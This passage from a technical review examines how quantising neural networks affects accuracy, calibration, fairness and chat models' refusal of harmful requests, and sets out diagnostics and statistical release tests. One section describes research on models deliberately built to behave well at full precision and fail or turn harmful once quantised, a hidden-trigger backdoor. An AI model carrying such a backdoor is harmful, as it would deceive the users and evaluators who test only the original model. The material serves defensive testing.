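This concern predates current language models. Dutta and colleagues cite two papers by Hooker and colleagues, from 2020 and 2021, which found that compressed image classifiers became more biased even when they kept their accuracy. Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy changed more within single classes than overall, but the evidence was convincing only at 4 bits.

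Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, looked for uneven losses on medical benchmarks. They used GPTQ to make int8 and 4-bit versions of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, quantising the weights and leaving the activations in floating point. On three multiple-choice tests, no int8 model lost more than 1.9% of its original score.

The paper also tests three of the models on HealthBench, a set of open-ended medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The int8 version of Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.6% of its score overall but 9.4% on emergency cases. The abstract nevertheless calls int8 universally safe and gives the largest loss as 1.9%, which is the maximum on the multiple-choice tests only.

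Even so, the emergency result is weak evidence of harm. The average score fell from 0.289 to 0.262 across only 19 cases, and one answer losing about half of the available marks would produce the same drop. Each model also graded its own answers, so quantisation could have changed the marking as well as the medical advice. Twagirayezu and Mitra treat the result as preliminary. Determining whether quantisation made the emergency advice worse would require a much larger set of cases and an independent grader.

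### Confidence and decision thresholds

Many systems use a model's probabilities as well as its top answer, for example to pass uncertain cases to a person. Quantisation could distort these probabilities without changing the top answers.

Dhahri and Urban checked this for ResNet-50 on an edge accelerator, using two measures. The first was expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. (This is unrelated to the calibration step that chooses activation ranges.) After ordinary training, the error was 0.232 in floating point and 0.229 on the chip. The model's confidence was already off by 23 percentage points on average, and conversion made it no worse. The second measure, the Brier score, also hardly changed. The result covers one image classifier whose accuracy had survived conversion, and a Transformer with damaged activations could behave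 differently.

Conversion can also move a model's scores past a fixed threshold. *TamilEOT* (2026) describes models that detect when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. Dynamic int8 changed their accuracy by between −0.10 and +0.36 points. Static int8 lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 4.03 points, but its AUC fell only from 0.904 to 0.899. The model still ranked finished turns above unfinished ones almost as well as before, but the old threshold separated them less accurately. Choosing a new threshold after conversion would probably recover much of this loss.

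Changing the decision threshold would do little for the larger model (20.3 million parameters). Static int8 lowered its accuracy by 12.76 points and its AUC from 0.922 to 0.792, so the model had become worse at ranking positive examples above negative ones. *TamilEOT* attributes the damage to activation ranges too wide for 256 calibration clips to cover, but coarse quantisation steps from a shared scale could produce the same result.

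The smaller static model also had the lowest false-positive rate in its comparison, 4.94%, so a developer who tracked only false positives would have chosen it, even though its overall accuracy was the second worst. A threshold shift can reduce one kind of error while making the other much worse.

### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, but accuracy tests don't measure whether they still do so after quantisation. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured refusals in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters before and after rounding their weights to 8 or 4 bits.

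The study used two settings. In the "forced start", the model received one of 562 harmful requests along with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and continued it. In the "free start", it received one of 400 prompts designed to get around its safety training and began the reply itself. Another language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

The table shows the change in the share of compliant replies, in percentage points. The changed-labels column counts the prompts for which the judge labelled the 8-bit model's reply differently from the unquantised model's.

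| Model | Changed labels, 8-bit, forced start | 8-bit shift, forced start | 4-bit shift, forced start | 4-bit shift, free start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

At 8 bits, none of the shifts was statistically significant, even though many individual replies changed. For Qwen2.5-3B, about 29 replies became harmful and 25 stopped being harmful, so the changes mostly cancelled out, as they did in the accuracy tests. Only 8% of the converted model's replies matched the original model's word for word. Repeated runs of the original model gave identical text, so the differences came from the conversion.

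At 4 bits, two shifts were significant, in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies more often, while Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer of the free-start prompts. The Llama shift was not a clear gain in safety, because the model also refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks. The size of the Qwen shift is uncertain. The judge missed many harmful replies, and the increase was 19.4 points based on Kaya's hand-assigned labels, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4.

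Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the weights would have the same effect by replacing the 4-bit rounding errors with shuffled or random errors of equal size. These errors moved the models in both directions, with an average effect close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the effect, and scaling them changed it almost in proportion. The outcome therefore depends on the particular rounding errors in a file, so another 4-bit method may produce a different result with the same model.

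This near-proportional relation may also explain why the 8-bit models showed no clear shift. With the same weight ranges, 8-bit steps are 17 times smaller than 4-bit ones, so a 4-bit shift of 10.3 points would shrink to about 0.6, which is too small for Kaya's measurements to detect. A moderate change is still possible, because the 95% interval for the 8-bit Llama model in the free-start setting runs from −3.8 to +1.0 points.

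In Twagirayezu and Mitra's medical refusal test, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B lost 17.8% of its refusals, although its accuracy on multiple-choice questions had barely changed. Meditron-7B, a clinical model, refused 46 of 450 harmful requests in 16-bit form, 45 with 8-bit weights and 33 with 4-bit weights. Refusal rates in 16-bit form ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across models, a much larger difference than conversion caused.

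The evidence on truthfulness is harder to interpret. On a test of whether models can spot false medical reasoning, int8 changed scores by no more than 0.8%. But Meditron-7B scored exactly 50% at every precision on this balanced two-choice test, so it probably always gave the same answer. BioMistral-7B scored 51.5% before conversion. Both models were so close to chance that they had almost no accuracy to lose. The more useful results come from Qwen2.5-7B, which stayed at 61.3%, and Med42-8B, which fell from 65.9% to 65.8%.

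These mostly reassuring 8-bit results come from schemes that round only the weights. Int8 activations seem to cause most of the answer flips, so a chat model that also rounds its activations to 8 bits (W8A8) could change more. Twagirayezu and Mitra also report that an earlier study by Chen and colleagues (2025) was less favourable. It tested several methods at 4 and 8 bits and found that both ordinary quantisation and quantisation-aware training weakened safety behaviour.

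### Failures that appear only after conversion

The changes in behaviour described so far were accidental, but Egashira and colleagues, whose work Kaya cites, showed that someone can also deliberately build a model that behaves well in its original form and differently once a user quantises it. Testing the original cannot rule this out, so anyone who relies on a converted model has to test the converted file itself, especially if the model or the file came from a third party.

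Frank and Ardis (2025), in *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization*, studied how large such a hidden failure could be. They used convolutional networks that recognise 37 breeds of cats and dogs. For each image, a second, smaller network, called a policy, set the number of bits, from 3 to 10, used for the activations in each layer. They trained some pairs of network and policy to stay accurate after quantisation, and others to be accurate at full precision but fail after quantisation. Both kinds had the same total number of bits to distribute, so the failing pairs couldn't simply use less precision.

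The reported losses were 10 to 65 points for several failing pairs and under 2 points for robust ones, although a few robust pairs in the full results lost up to 4.9. The clearest case is ResNet-18, where the robust and failing networks were almost equally accurate before quantisation. The table shows the results of combining each network with each policy.

| ResNet-18 network | Full precision (%) | Robust policy (%) | Failing policy (%) | Random choice of bits (%) |
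|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.03 | 87.92 | 87.68 | 87.79 |
| Trained to be robust | 88.17 | 87.95 | 87.71 | 88.06 |
| Trained to fail | 88.09 | 87.08 | 63.70 | 82.50 |

The large failure occurred only when the failing network was combined with the failing policy. The ordinary network lost only 0.35 points under that policy, and the failing network lost about one point under the robust policy. A developer who tested the failing network with the robust policy would have had little reason for concern.

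These experiments show that two networks with the same design and nearly the same accuracy can react very differently to quantisation. They cannot show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers deliberately trained for this failure. Their quantisation method also differs from ordinary int8, including dynamic-range conversion, which uses 8 bits for every input and layer.

Such a weakness may show faintly before quantisation. When Frank and Ardis blurred, rotated or otherwise altered the test images, the failing ResNet-18 tended to do slightly worse than the robust one at full precision. These small differences came from a single pair of networks, so checking for them can't replace testing the quantised model.

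### The same int8 file on different runtimes

Even a test of the converted file may not show how the model will behave on its final device. Different runtimes, the software that executes a model, can round intermediate results differently or compute an operation in a different order.

Comparisons between tools usually mix the effect of their arithmetic with differences in the conversion itself. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, for example, an 8-bit DenseNet-121 lost 19.0 points on wildlife photographs with TensorFlow Lite and 8.3 with Core ML. The two tools produced different files, so the gap could come from either the chosen scales or the arithmetic.

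Yadav (2026), in *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?*, separated the two by running identical int8 files in different ways. The models were a convolutional network with 61,000 parameters and versions of MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier. None was a Transformer, and the largest had only 2.3 million parameters.

The first difference appeared on an ordinary computer. TensorFlow Lite has simple reference versions of its operations, which serve as a standard for the expected output, but it uses faster versions by default. The same model file classified 265 of 300 images correctly with the reference operations and 262 with the default ones. Six predictions changed, three of them because of ties.

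Yadav then scored 430 int8 models both ways. On average, accuracy differed by 0.009 percentage points, but one model classified 13 fewer images correctly with the reference operations and another classified eight more. Each test set had about 300 images, so the choice of operations could change a single model's accuracy by more than 4 percentage points.

The two microcontrollers in the study also behaved differently. On the ESP32-S3, all 120 output values for 20 photographs matched the reference exactly, but only after Yadav repaired a fault that made the chip maker's software write past the end of its allocated memory and crash the board. A newer release of the software did not have this fault.

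The RP2040 ran three of the models without crashing but did not always reproduce the reference outputs. The smallest model matched exactly on 5 of 20 photographs, and the other two on 18 and 17. The predicted class agreed more often, on 18, 19 and 20 photographs respectively. Many of the exact matches came from outputs that had reached the int8 limits, where small errors have no effect. All layers matched until the average that each network takes over the whole image near its end.

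Large Transformers may be more or less sensitive to these differences, and this study doesn't show which. Runtimes do have more ways to differ when running them, since integer softmax, GELU and LayerNorm all exist in several versions. If a converter computes LayerNorm's average as a separate step, a fault like the RP2040's could affect every block of the network instead of one operation near the end.

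## How to find a failure before deployment

Engineers can start looking for failures by checking the original model before converting it. These first checks take minutes and mainly help in choosing a conversion scheme. Later checks take longer, and only a test of the final file on the device that will run it can justify a release.

### Inspecting the floating-point model

Extreme weights are the easiest problem to find, because the search needs no input data. For each row of each weight matrix, an engineer can compare the largest absolute weight with a typical one, such as the median. In LLaMA3-70B, this would have revealed a weight of 93 in a matrix whose counterpart in LLaMA2-70B has no weight above 0.07.

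To check activations, the engineer runs typical inputs through the model and records statistics for every tensor that the planned scheme will round. The most useful are the largest absolute value, the kurtosis, and the ratio R of that largest value to the 99.9th percentile of absolute values. If a symmetric int8 scale covers the largest value, 99.9% of the values lie within 127/R steps of zero. They round to 27 levels when R is 10 and seven when R is 50, and all of them round to zero when R exceeds 254.

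This ratio can miss an outlier channel. Each of BERT-base's 768 channels holds 0.13% of the values, so if one is an outlier channel, the 99.9th percentile falls among its values and R looks harmless. Recording the largest value in every channel and in every token avoids this problem and separates outlier channels from spikes. *Efficient AI Model Deployment Using Quantization Analysis Tool* describes software from 2026 that overlays histograms of each layer's values before and after quantisation, which makes clipping and extreme values visible.

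A modest sample is enough to find the order of magnitude of a model's peak activation. Chen and colleagues surveyed the largest activations in open language models and, for four models, repeated the measurement on random subsets of 1,000 texts. The standard deviation of the peak was at most 10.1% of its mean, though rare inputs could still produce larger values.

### An int8 probe of eight models

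Chen and colleagues also tested whether high peaks lead to large rounding errors. In each of eight models, they took the layer with the highest peak in the residual stream, set a single symmetric int8 scale from 128 samples, and measured the signal-to-quantisation-noise ratio (SQNR) on 256 samples. They did this once with a scale that covered the largest value and once with a scale that clipped at the 99.9th percentile.

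| Models | SQNR, largest value covered | SQNR, 99.9% clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 29.1 dB | 26.3 dB |
| Most models with medium or high peaks | about 10–14 dB | about 0.2–0.4 dB |

The two columns together suggest that the wide scale rounds almost all of the ordinary values to zero, which is worse damage than an SQNR of 10 to 14 dB seems to indicate. After clipping, the SQNR is 0.2 to 0.4 dB, so the error has 91–95% of the signal's power. The extreme values must therefore have held nearly all of that power, leaving at most 5–9% for the ordinary ones. With the wide scale, the error has 4–10% of the signal's power, which is about what rounding almost all of the ordinary values to zero would produce.

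A low peak did not guarantee a good result. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has a peak of 132, close to the 122 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, but its SQNR was substantially lower. Qwen3.5-9B, which peaks at 956, also had a substantially lower SQNR than Qwen3.5-0.8B. The size of the ordinary values may explain part of this. In the token with the peak, the median value was 2.2 in the 0.8-billion-parameter model and 0.72 in the 35-billion-parameter one.

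The probe examined one layer per model and did not measure task scores, and Chen and colleagues call it a sanity check. A high peak is a good reason not to round that tensor with one shared scale, but it is little help in judging schemes that leave the residual stream in floating point. A low peak is not enough to approve a model for any scheme.

### Why outlier statistics rank models poorly

Kurtosis has similar limits. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports both kurtosis and W8A8 perplexity for language models that share a pre-norm design but differ in training settings.

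| Training settings | Kurtosis | Perplexity before | Perplexity at W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 ± 50.1 |
| No dropout | 46.7 | 15.53 | 105.9 ± 25.0 |
| Higher learning rate | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 ± 10.7 |

The model with the highest kurtosis had the lowest perplexity after conversion, although results varied widely between runs. Kurtosis was more informative in a model with gated attention, where changing the optimiser's settings lowered it from 29 to 16 and the rise in perplexity from quantisation shrank to 0.76. Kurtosis therefore seems more useful for recognising a model with few outliers than for ranking models that have many.

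At 4 bits, outlier statistics can be misleading. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained the same language models with six optimisers, stopped each at the same validation loss, and then rounded the weights and inputs of all linear layers to 4 bits. Among the models with 760 million parameters, accuracy after rounding ranged from 46.2% to 59.3%. The model trained with the Shampoo optimiser had the highest ratio of largest to median activation but performed best after rounding. The model trained with Muon had the lowest ratio and scored 50.0%.

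Errors are much smaller at 8 bits, and outliers would matter more with a single scale for the whole tensor than with the separate scale per row used here. Even so, statistics from one layer cannot show how an error propagates through the rest of the network.

### Separating weights, activations and calibration

If a converted model scores badly, the engineer should first rule out faults unrelated to rounding. Google recommends converting the model to LiteRT without quantisation as a baseline. If that file is accurate and the int8 file is not, the fault lies in the quantised operations. For simulated quantisation, Nagel and colleagues suggest setting every tensor to 32 bits, or bypassing the rounding, and checking that the original accuracy returns.

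The next comparison is between W8A16, W8A8 and W16A8 (16-bit weights and 8-bit activations). LiteRT's guide lists no W16A8 mode, so that version usually has to run in simulation. *Neural Network Quantization with AI Model Efficiency Toolkit (AIMET)* (2022) sets out the same order of tests for Qualcomm's AIMET toolkit.

Changing how the software sets the activation scales then separates calibration faults from other activation problems.

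| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The unquantised export is already wrong | A fault in preprocessing, export or the runtime |
| W8A16 fails, W16A8 works | A few large weights set the scale, as in LLaMA3-70B |
| W16A8 fails, W8A16 works | Extreme activations or unsuitable ranges |
| Both work, W8A8 fails | Errors that add up, or a faulty integer operation |
| Fixed per-tensor scales fail, run-time per-tensor scales work | Fixed ranges that clip new values, or that one unusual sample made too wide |
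| Run-time per-tensor scales fail, per-token scales work | Spikes in a few tokens |
| Per-token scales fail too | Outlier channels |
| Int8 matrix multiplications work, full-integer conversion fails | Residual sums, softmax, GELU or normalisation |

Each comparison should change only one thing, but LiteRT's ready-made modes do not always allow this. Moving from dynamic-range to full-integer conversion, for example, changes several things at once. The 16-bit activation mode still takes fixed ranges from the calibration samples, so it clips values far outside them. An engineer who wants to test the weights alone should therefore leave the activations in floating point.

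A few hundred test items are enough to identify the cause of a collapse, but too few to explain a loss of one or two points. They will not reveal a cause that affects only unusual inputs.

### Finding the layer

Google's guide *Quantization Debugger* describes a LiteRT tool for locating quantisation errors. The tool runs sample inputs through the model and compares each quantised tensor with its floating-point counterpart. For every tensor, it reports the size, mean error, standard deviation of the error, largest absolute error and mean squared error.

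The guide then divides the root mean squared error by the scale. Ordinary rounding gives a ratio of 1/√12, or about 0.289. The guide's example flags every layer with a ratio above 0.7 for investigation.

A high ratio can reveal clipping or a badly computed operation, but the ratio does not detect a step that is too coarse. In the earlier vector of 768 values, an outlier of 60 lowered the SQNR of the ordinary values by almost 25 dB, yet the ratio is still 0.289. With an outlier of 600, nearly all the ordinary values round to zero and the ratio falls to 0.21, which looks better than normal. An engineer therefore also has to check the width of each range, which the guide plots. The tool accepts custom metrics, so it can compute the SQNR of the ordinary channels separately.

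The debugger has two modes. By default, the original and quantised versions of an operation receive the same input, taken from the previous quantised operation, so the comparison shows only the error that this operation adds. In the second mode, the original and quantised models run separately, so the comparison also includes every error inherited from earlier layers.

Once the suspect layers are known, the converter can leave them in floating point. In the guide's example, a MobileNet v3 image classifier, doing this for about 10 of 111 layers improved accuracy notably but did not fully restore it. On an integer-only accelerator, the floating-point layers have to run on another processor, and moving data between the two slows the model down.

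### How small errors grow

A layer can add very little error and still be part of a serious failure, because later layers may amplify what they inherit. Vlassis and colleagues measure the relative squared error after module ℓ as

R_ℓ = ‖h_ℓ^q − h_ℓ‖² / ‖h_ℓ‖² = A_ℓ + B_ℓ + C_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the original activation vector and h_ℓ^q the quantised one. A_ℓ comes from errors in the module's input, B_ℓ from quantising the module itself, and C_ℓ from the interaction of the two. The gain, G_ℓ = A_ℓ / R_{ℓ−1}, measures how much a module enlarges or shrinks the error it inherits.

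Suppose that each of 50 modules adds a relative error of 0.001, an SQNR of 30 dB, and that the interaction is negligible.

| Gain of each module | Relative error after 50 modules | SQNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 20 dB |
| 1.0 | 0.050 | 13 dB |
| 1.1 | 1.16 | −0.7 dB |

Every module looks equally healthy on its own, but in the last case the final error is larger than the signal.

In nearly all cases, most of the error in a layer of the 4-bit models was inherited from earlier layers. Vlassis and colleagues found that a linear layer's gain, or how much it amplifies the inherited error relative to the signal, depended almost entirely on direction. A layer amplifies an error if its weights stretch the error more than they stretch the signal. The models trained with Muon had the highest gains in their linear layers, which may explain why they lost so much accuracy despite having small outliers.

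The relative error at the end of the network correlated strongly with accuracy after quantisation, but the published comparison covers only six models, each with 760 million parameters and trained with a different optimiser. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the signal-to-noise ratio inside the network to explain losses. It covers 76 quantised configurations from five model families and attributes the differences between them to errors that arise in individual modules and accumulate across layers.

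Such measurements can flag a bad conversion without a full evaluation because they need sample inputs but no correct answers, though they still require running the quantised model. Like an SQNR for a whole tensor, R can also miss damage to the ordinary channels when there is a large spike. Comparing the output probabilities of the original and quantised models avoids this problem, and *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) does so over the entire vocabulary instead of only the answer options. None of these measures shows whether a change harms users.

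### Restoring one module at a time

Engineers can also measure a module's effect on the model's answers directly. Nagel and colleagues quantise one tensor at a time and leave the rest of the network at 32 bits. Engineers can instead quantise the whole network and restore one tensor at a time to 32 bits, which is how the 2021 study of BERT-base traced the model's failure to the residual sums.

The two tests can give different answers. If either of two layers is enough to ruin the output, quantising one layer at a time identifies both, but restoring one at a time doesn't help because the other still ruins the output. *Exploring Neural Networks Quantization via Layer-Wise Quantization Analysis* (2020) quantises one layer at a time and assumes that the losses from individual layers add up to the total. It found that a few layers usually caused most of the degradation.

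Recent restoration results contradict that assumption, at least at lower precision. Han (2026), in *Beyond Bitwidth*, restored 144 modules of Qwen3-8B one at a time and counted how many of the original model's correct answers the quantised model kept. For two versions with 4-bit weights, the separate gains on Korean questions added up to 5.4 and 7.6 times the gain from restoring all the modules together. For three versions with 3-bit weights, the ratio was negative. The modules that mattered most for Korean were also largely different from those for reasoning, with rank correlations between −0.05 and 0.26.

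Chance may have inflated these sums. All 144 comparisons share one quantised baseline, so if that baseline scored 0.1 points too low by luck, the total would be about 14 points too high. Under either explanation, a ranking of single modules can suggest which ones to protect, but the engineer still needs to test the chosen combination as a whole.

### Testing the converted file

All these diagnostic steps can run in simulation, but the release test needs the exact file, runtime and device that users will have. It starts by checking what the device computes. For each module, Han records which GPU routine runs, the stored type of the weights, whether the activations are quantised, and whether any part has fallen back to floating point. On microcontrollers, the engineer can compare every output value with reference operations, as Yadav did. Such checks found three defects in the chip maker's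 library besides the memory fault described earlier.

A quantised model can run correctly and still produce useless output. Han's 2-bit version of Qwen3-8B ran through the intended GPU routines, but it repeated itself on all 1,302 questions that required written answers and never gave a readable answer.

Faults in the serving software can also look like quantisation damage. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B. It scored 17.7% when run in vLLM, compared with 57.2% for the original model. The same file lost much less in a spot check with another library, which pointed to a bug in vLLM.

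### Comparing the same items

The two versions should answer the same questions, and the comparison should use each pair of answers. Let b be the number of items that only the original gets right and c the number that only the converted model gets right. If conversion causes no net harm, each flip is equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks this with

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

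In the earlier example, 1,000 items had 40 losses and 30 gains, so z = 10/√70, or about 1.2. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact one-sided version based on the binomial distribution. It gives a probability of about 0.14 of seeing at least 40 losses among 70 flips by chance. The 95% interval for the net loss is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

or −0.6 to 2.6 points. The test has therefore not shown any harm, but it has not ruled out a loss of 2.6 points either.

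Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the original model scored 70%, treating the two scores as independent samples would widen the interval from ±1.6 points to about ±4.

The required number of items depends on the flip rate p and on the smallest loss δ worth detecting. Rearranging the power formula of Kübler and colleagues gives

N ≈ p · (1.645 + z_power)² / δ²

for a one-sided test at the 5% level, where z_power is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection and 1.645 for a 95% chance. The table applies this to a loss of one point.

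| Share of answers that flip | Items for an 80% chance | Items for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| 4% | 2,500 | 4,300 |
| 7% | 4,300 | 7,600 |
| 14% | 8,700 | 15,200 |

Detecting half a point takes four times as many items. A test with 164 problems, such as HumanEval, cannot come close.

Large test sets take a lot of computation to run, and many of their questions don't help reveal damage because neither the original nor the compressed model ever changes its answer. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its replies, and dropped the questions whose result never changed. This removed almost half of the questions but kept 86% of those whose result changed after compression in one compressed version, and 89% in another. Accuracy on the reduced set is no longer meaningful, and the set may miss systematic damage to questions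 whose results don't change under random noise.

### Flips and net losses in int8 models

Kübler and colleagues applied their test to about 25,000 questions for Llama 3.1 8B and 20,000 for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Model and version | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers that flipped | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, same command run again | +0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| 8B, different software library | +0.08 | 2.8% | 0.79 |
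| 8B, W8A16 | −0.11 | 4.5% | 0.21 |
| 8B, W8A8 | −0.02 | 7.5% | 0.46 |
| 70B, W8A8 | −0.61 | 4.2% | 0.00001 |

The larger int8 model had fewer flips than the smaller one, but only the larger one had clearly become worse. Kübler and colleagues conclude that the flip rate is poor evidence of degradation, especially since the original model's answers also flip between runs. Dutta and colleagues had missed this background rate.

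Flips are still worth recording where consistency matters, for example when a business has already checked the original model's answers. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proposes a similar measure, the overlap between the questions that each version of the model answers correctly. Running the original twice shows how many flips occur without quantisation.

The W8A16 row shows that an overall result can hide a loss on one task. The pooled test detected no drop, but a second test, based on the largest drop in any single task, gave a p-value of 0.014. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of three such tests gives a p-value below 0.05. This catches more kinds of damage but can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%.

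### Subgroups, unusual inputs and safety prompts

Important groups need their own test items because compression can do more damage in one group than it does overall. In Han's results, Qwen3-8B with 4-bit weights kept 90.0% of the original's correct answers overall but only 82.8% in Korean. If one group makes up 5% of a 4,300-item test, it has 215 items. At a flip rate of 7%, a loss in that group must then be at least 4.5 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

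The choice of score also affects which model looks most damaged. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026) tested four image classifiers after full int8 conversion. Accuracy fell by about 6% in ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 and by only 1–2% in Wide ResNet-50. But Wide ResNet-50 had the largest drop in AUC, 8%, so its ranking of cases worsened the most.

The test set should also contain inputs that differ from the calibration samples, such as long documents, other languages or poor photographs, since Hu and colleagues usually found more disagreements on shifted data. If the model uses fixed scales, the engineer should log how many activations exceed their calibrated range on these inputs, because a rise in this clipping can reveal a weakness before many answers change.

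Safety tests need both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, and they need more prompts than usual. If about 10% of the labels change, as they did for two of Kaya's 8-bit models, a two-sided test on 562 prompts has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 3.7 points and is more likely to miss smaller shifts.

### A release rule

An engineer who tries many versions and keeps the best will tend to pick one that did well partly by luck. For example, in Han's first attempt, a mix of 4-bit and 8-bit weights ranked first among the 4-bit candidates on the development set, where it kept 90.8% of the correct Korean answers. On new questions it kept 87.7%, and its loss in reasoning grew from 5.1 to 9.0 points.

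For the second attempt, Han used separate question sets for diagnosis, selection and the final test, and fixed the limits in advance. The chosen version had to keep at least 90% of the original's correct answers, both overall and in Korean, and lose no more than three points overall, in numerical tasks or in reasoning. Han also set limits for malformed output, memory and speed. One version met every limit, but it cleared the Korean one by only 0.36 points. The original answered about 809 of the Korean questions correctly, so the 95% interval for the share kept is roughly 88% to 92%, and the version could have failed on a different set of questions.

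A stricter rule applies the limit to the uncertainty as well as to the measured loss. A file is ready for release if all of these conditions hold:

1. The unquantised export matches the original model.
2. Every operation on the target device runs at the intended precision, and its outputs match the reference or differ by an amount that the later tests cover.
3. The upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for the net loss is below a tolerance chosen in advance.
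4. The same is true for each important group, for shifted inputs and for safety prompts, with tolerances that suit the harm an error could cause.
5. The flip rate is close to that of a repeated run of the original, or someone has read a sample of the changed answers.
6. The final test used new items, and the engineer ran it once, on the file that users will receive.

In the example with 40 losses and 30 gains, the upper end of the interval is 2.4 points, so the file would fail a one-point tolerance even though the measured loss is exactly one point and not statistically significant. If the true loss is zero, the sample sizes in the earlier table give an 80% or 95% chance of passing that tolerance.

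A passing test result applies only to the tested combination of model, converter, runtime and device. Further training can also change the result, so a fine-tuned or updated model needs a new test. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the damage from 3-bit weights differed between the stages of SmolLM3's training after pretraining.

### What to record with a compressed model

Han did not keep the final files, and two builds from the same recipe, calibration data and code turned out not to be identical. Nobody has measured whether their quality differs. Anyone who publishes or deploys a compressed model should therefore keep the file itself, along with:

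- a cryptographic hash of the file, and the exact version of the original model
- the bits used for weights and activations, and a list of operations left in floating point
- which values share a scale, and whether the activation scales are fixed or computed at run time
- the calibration samples, their preprocessing and the method that set the ranges
- any repairs, with their settings
- the versions of the converter, runtime and device software
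- the largest activation and weight, with the tensors that contain them
- losses, gains and sample sizes for the whole test and for each group, with the flip rate of a repeated run
- the release limits, the date on which the team fixed them, and any test that the model failed
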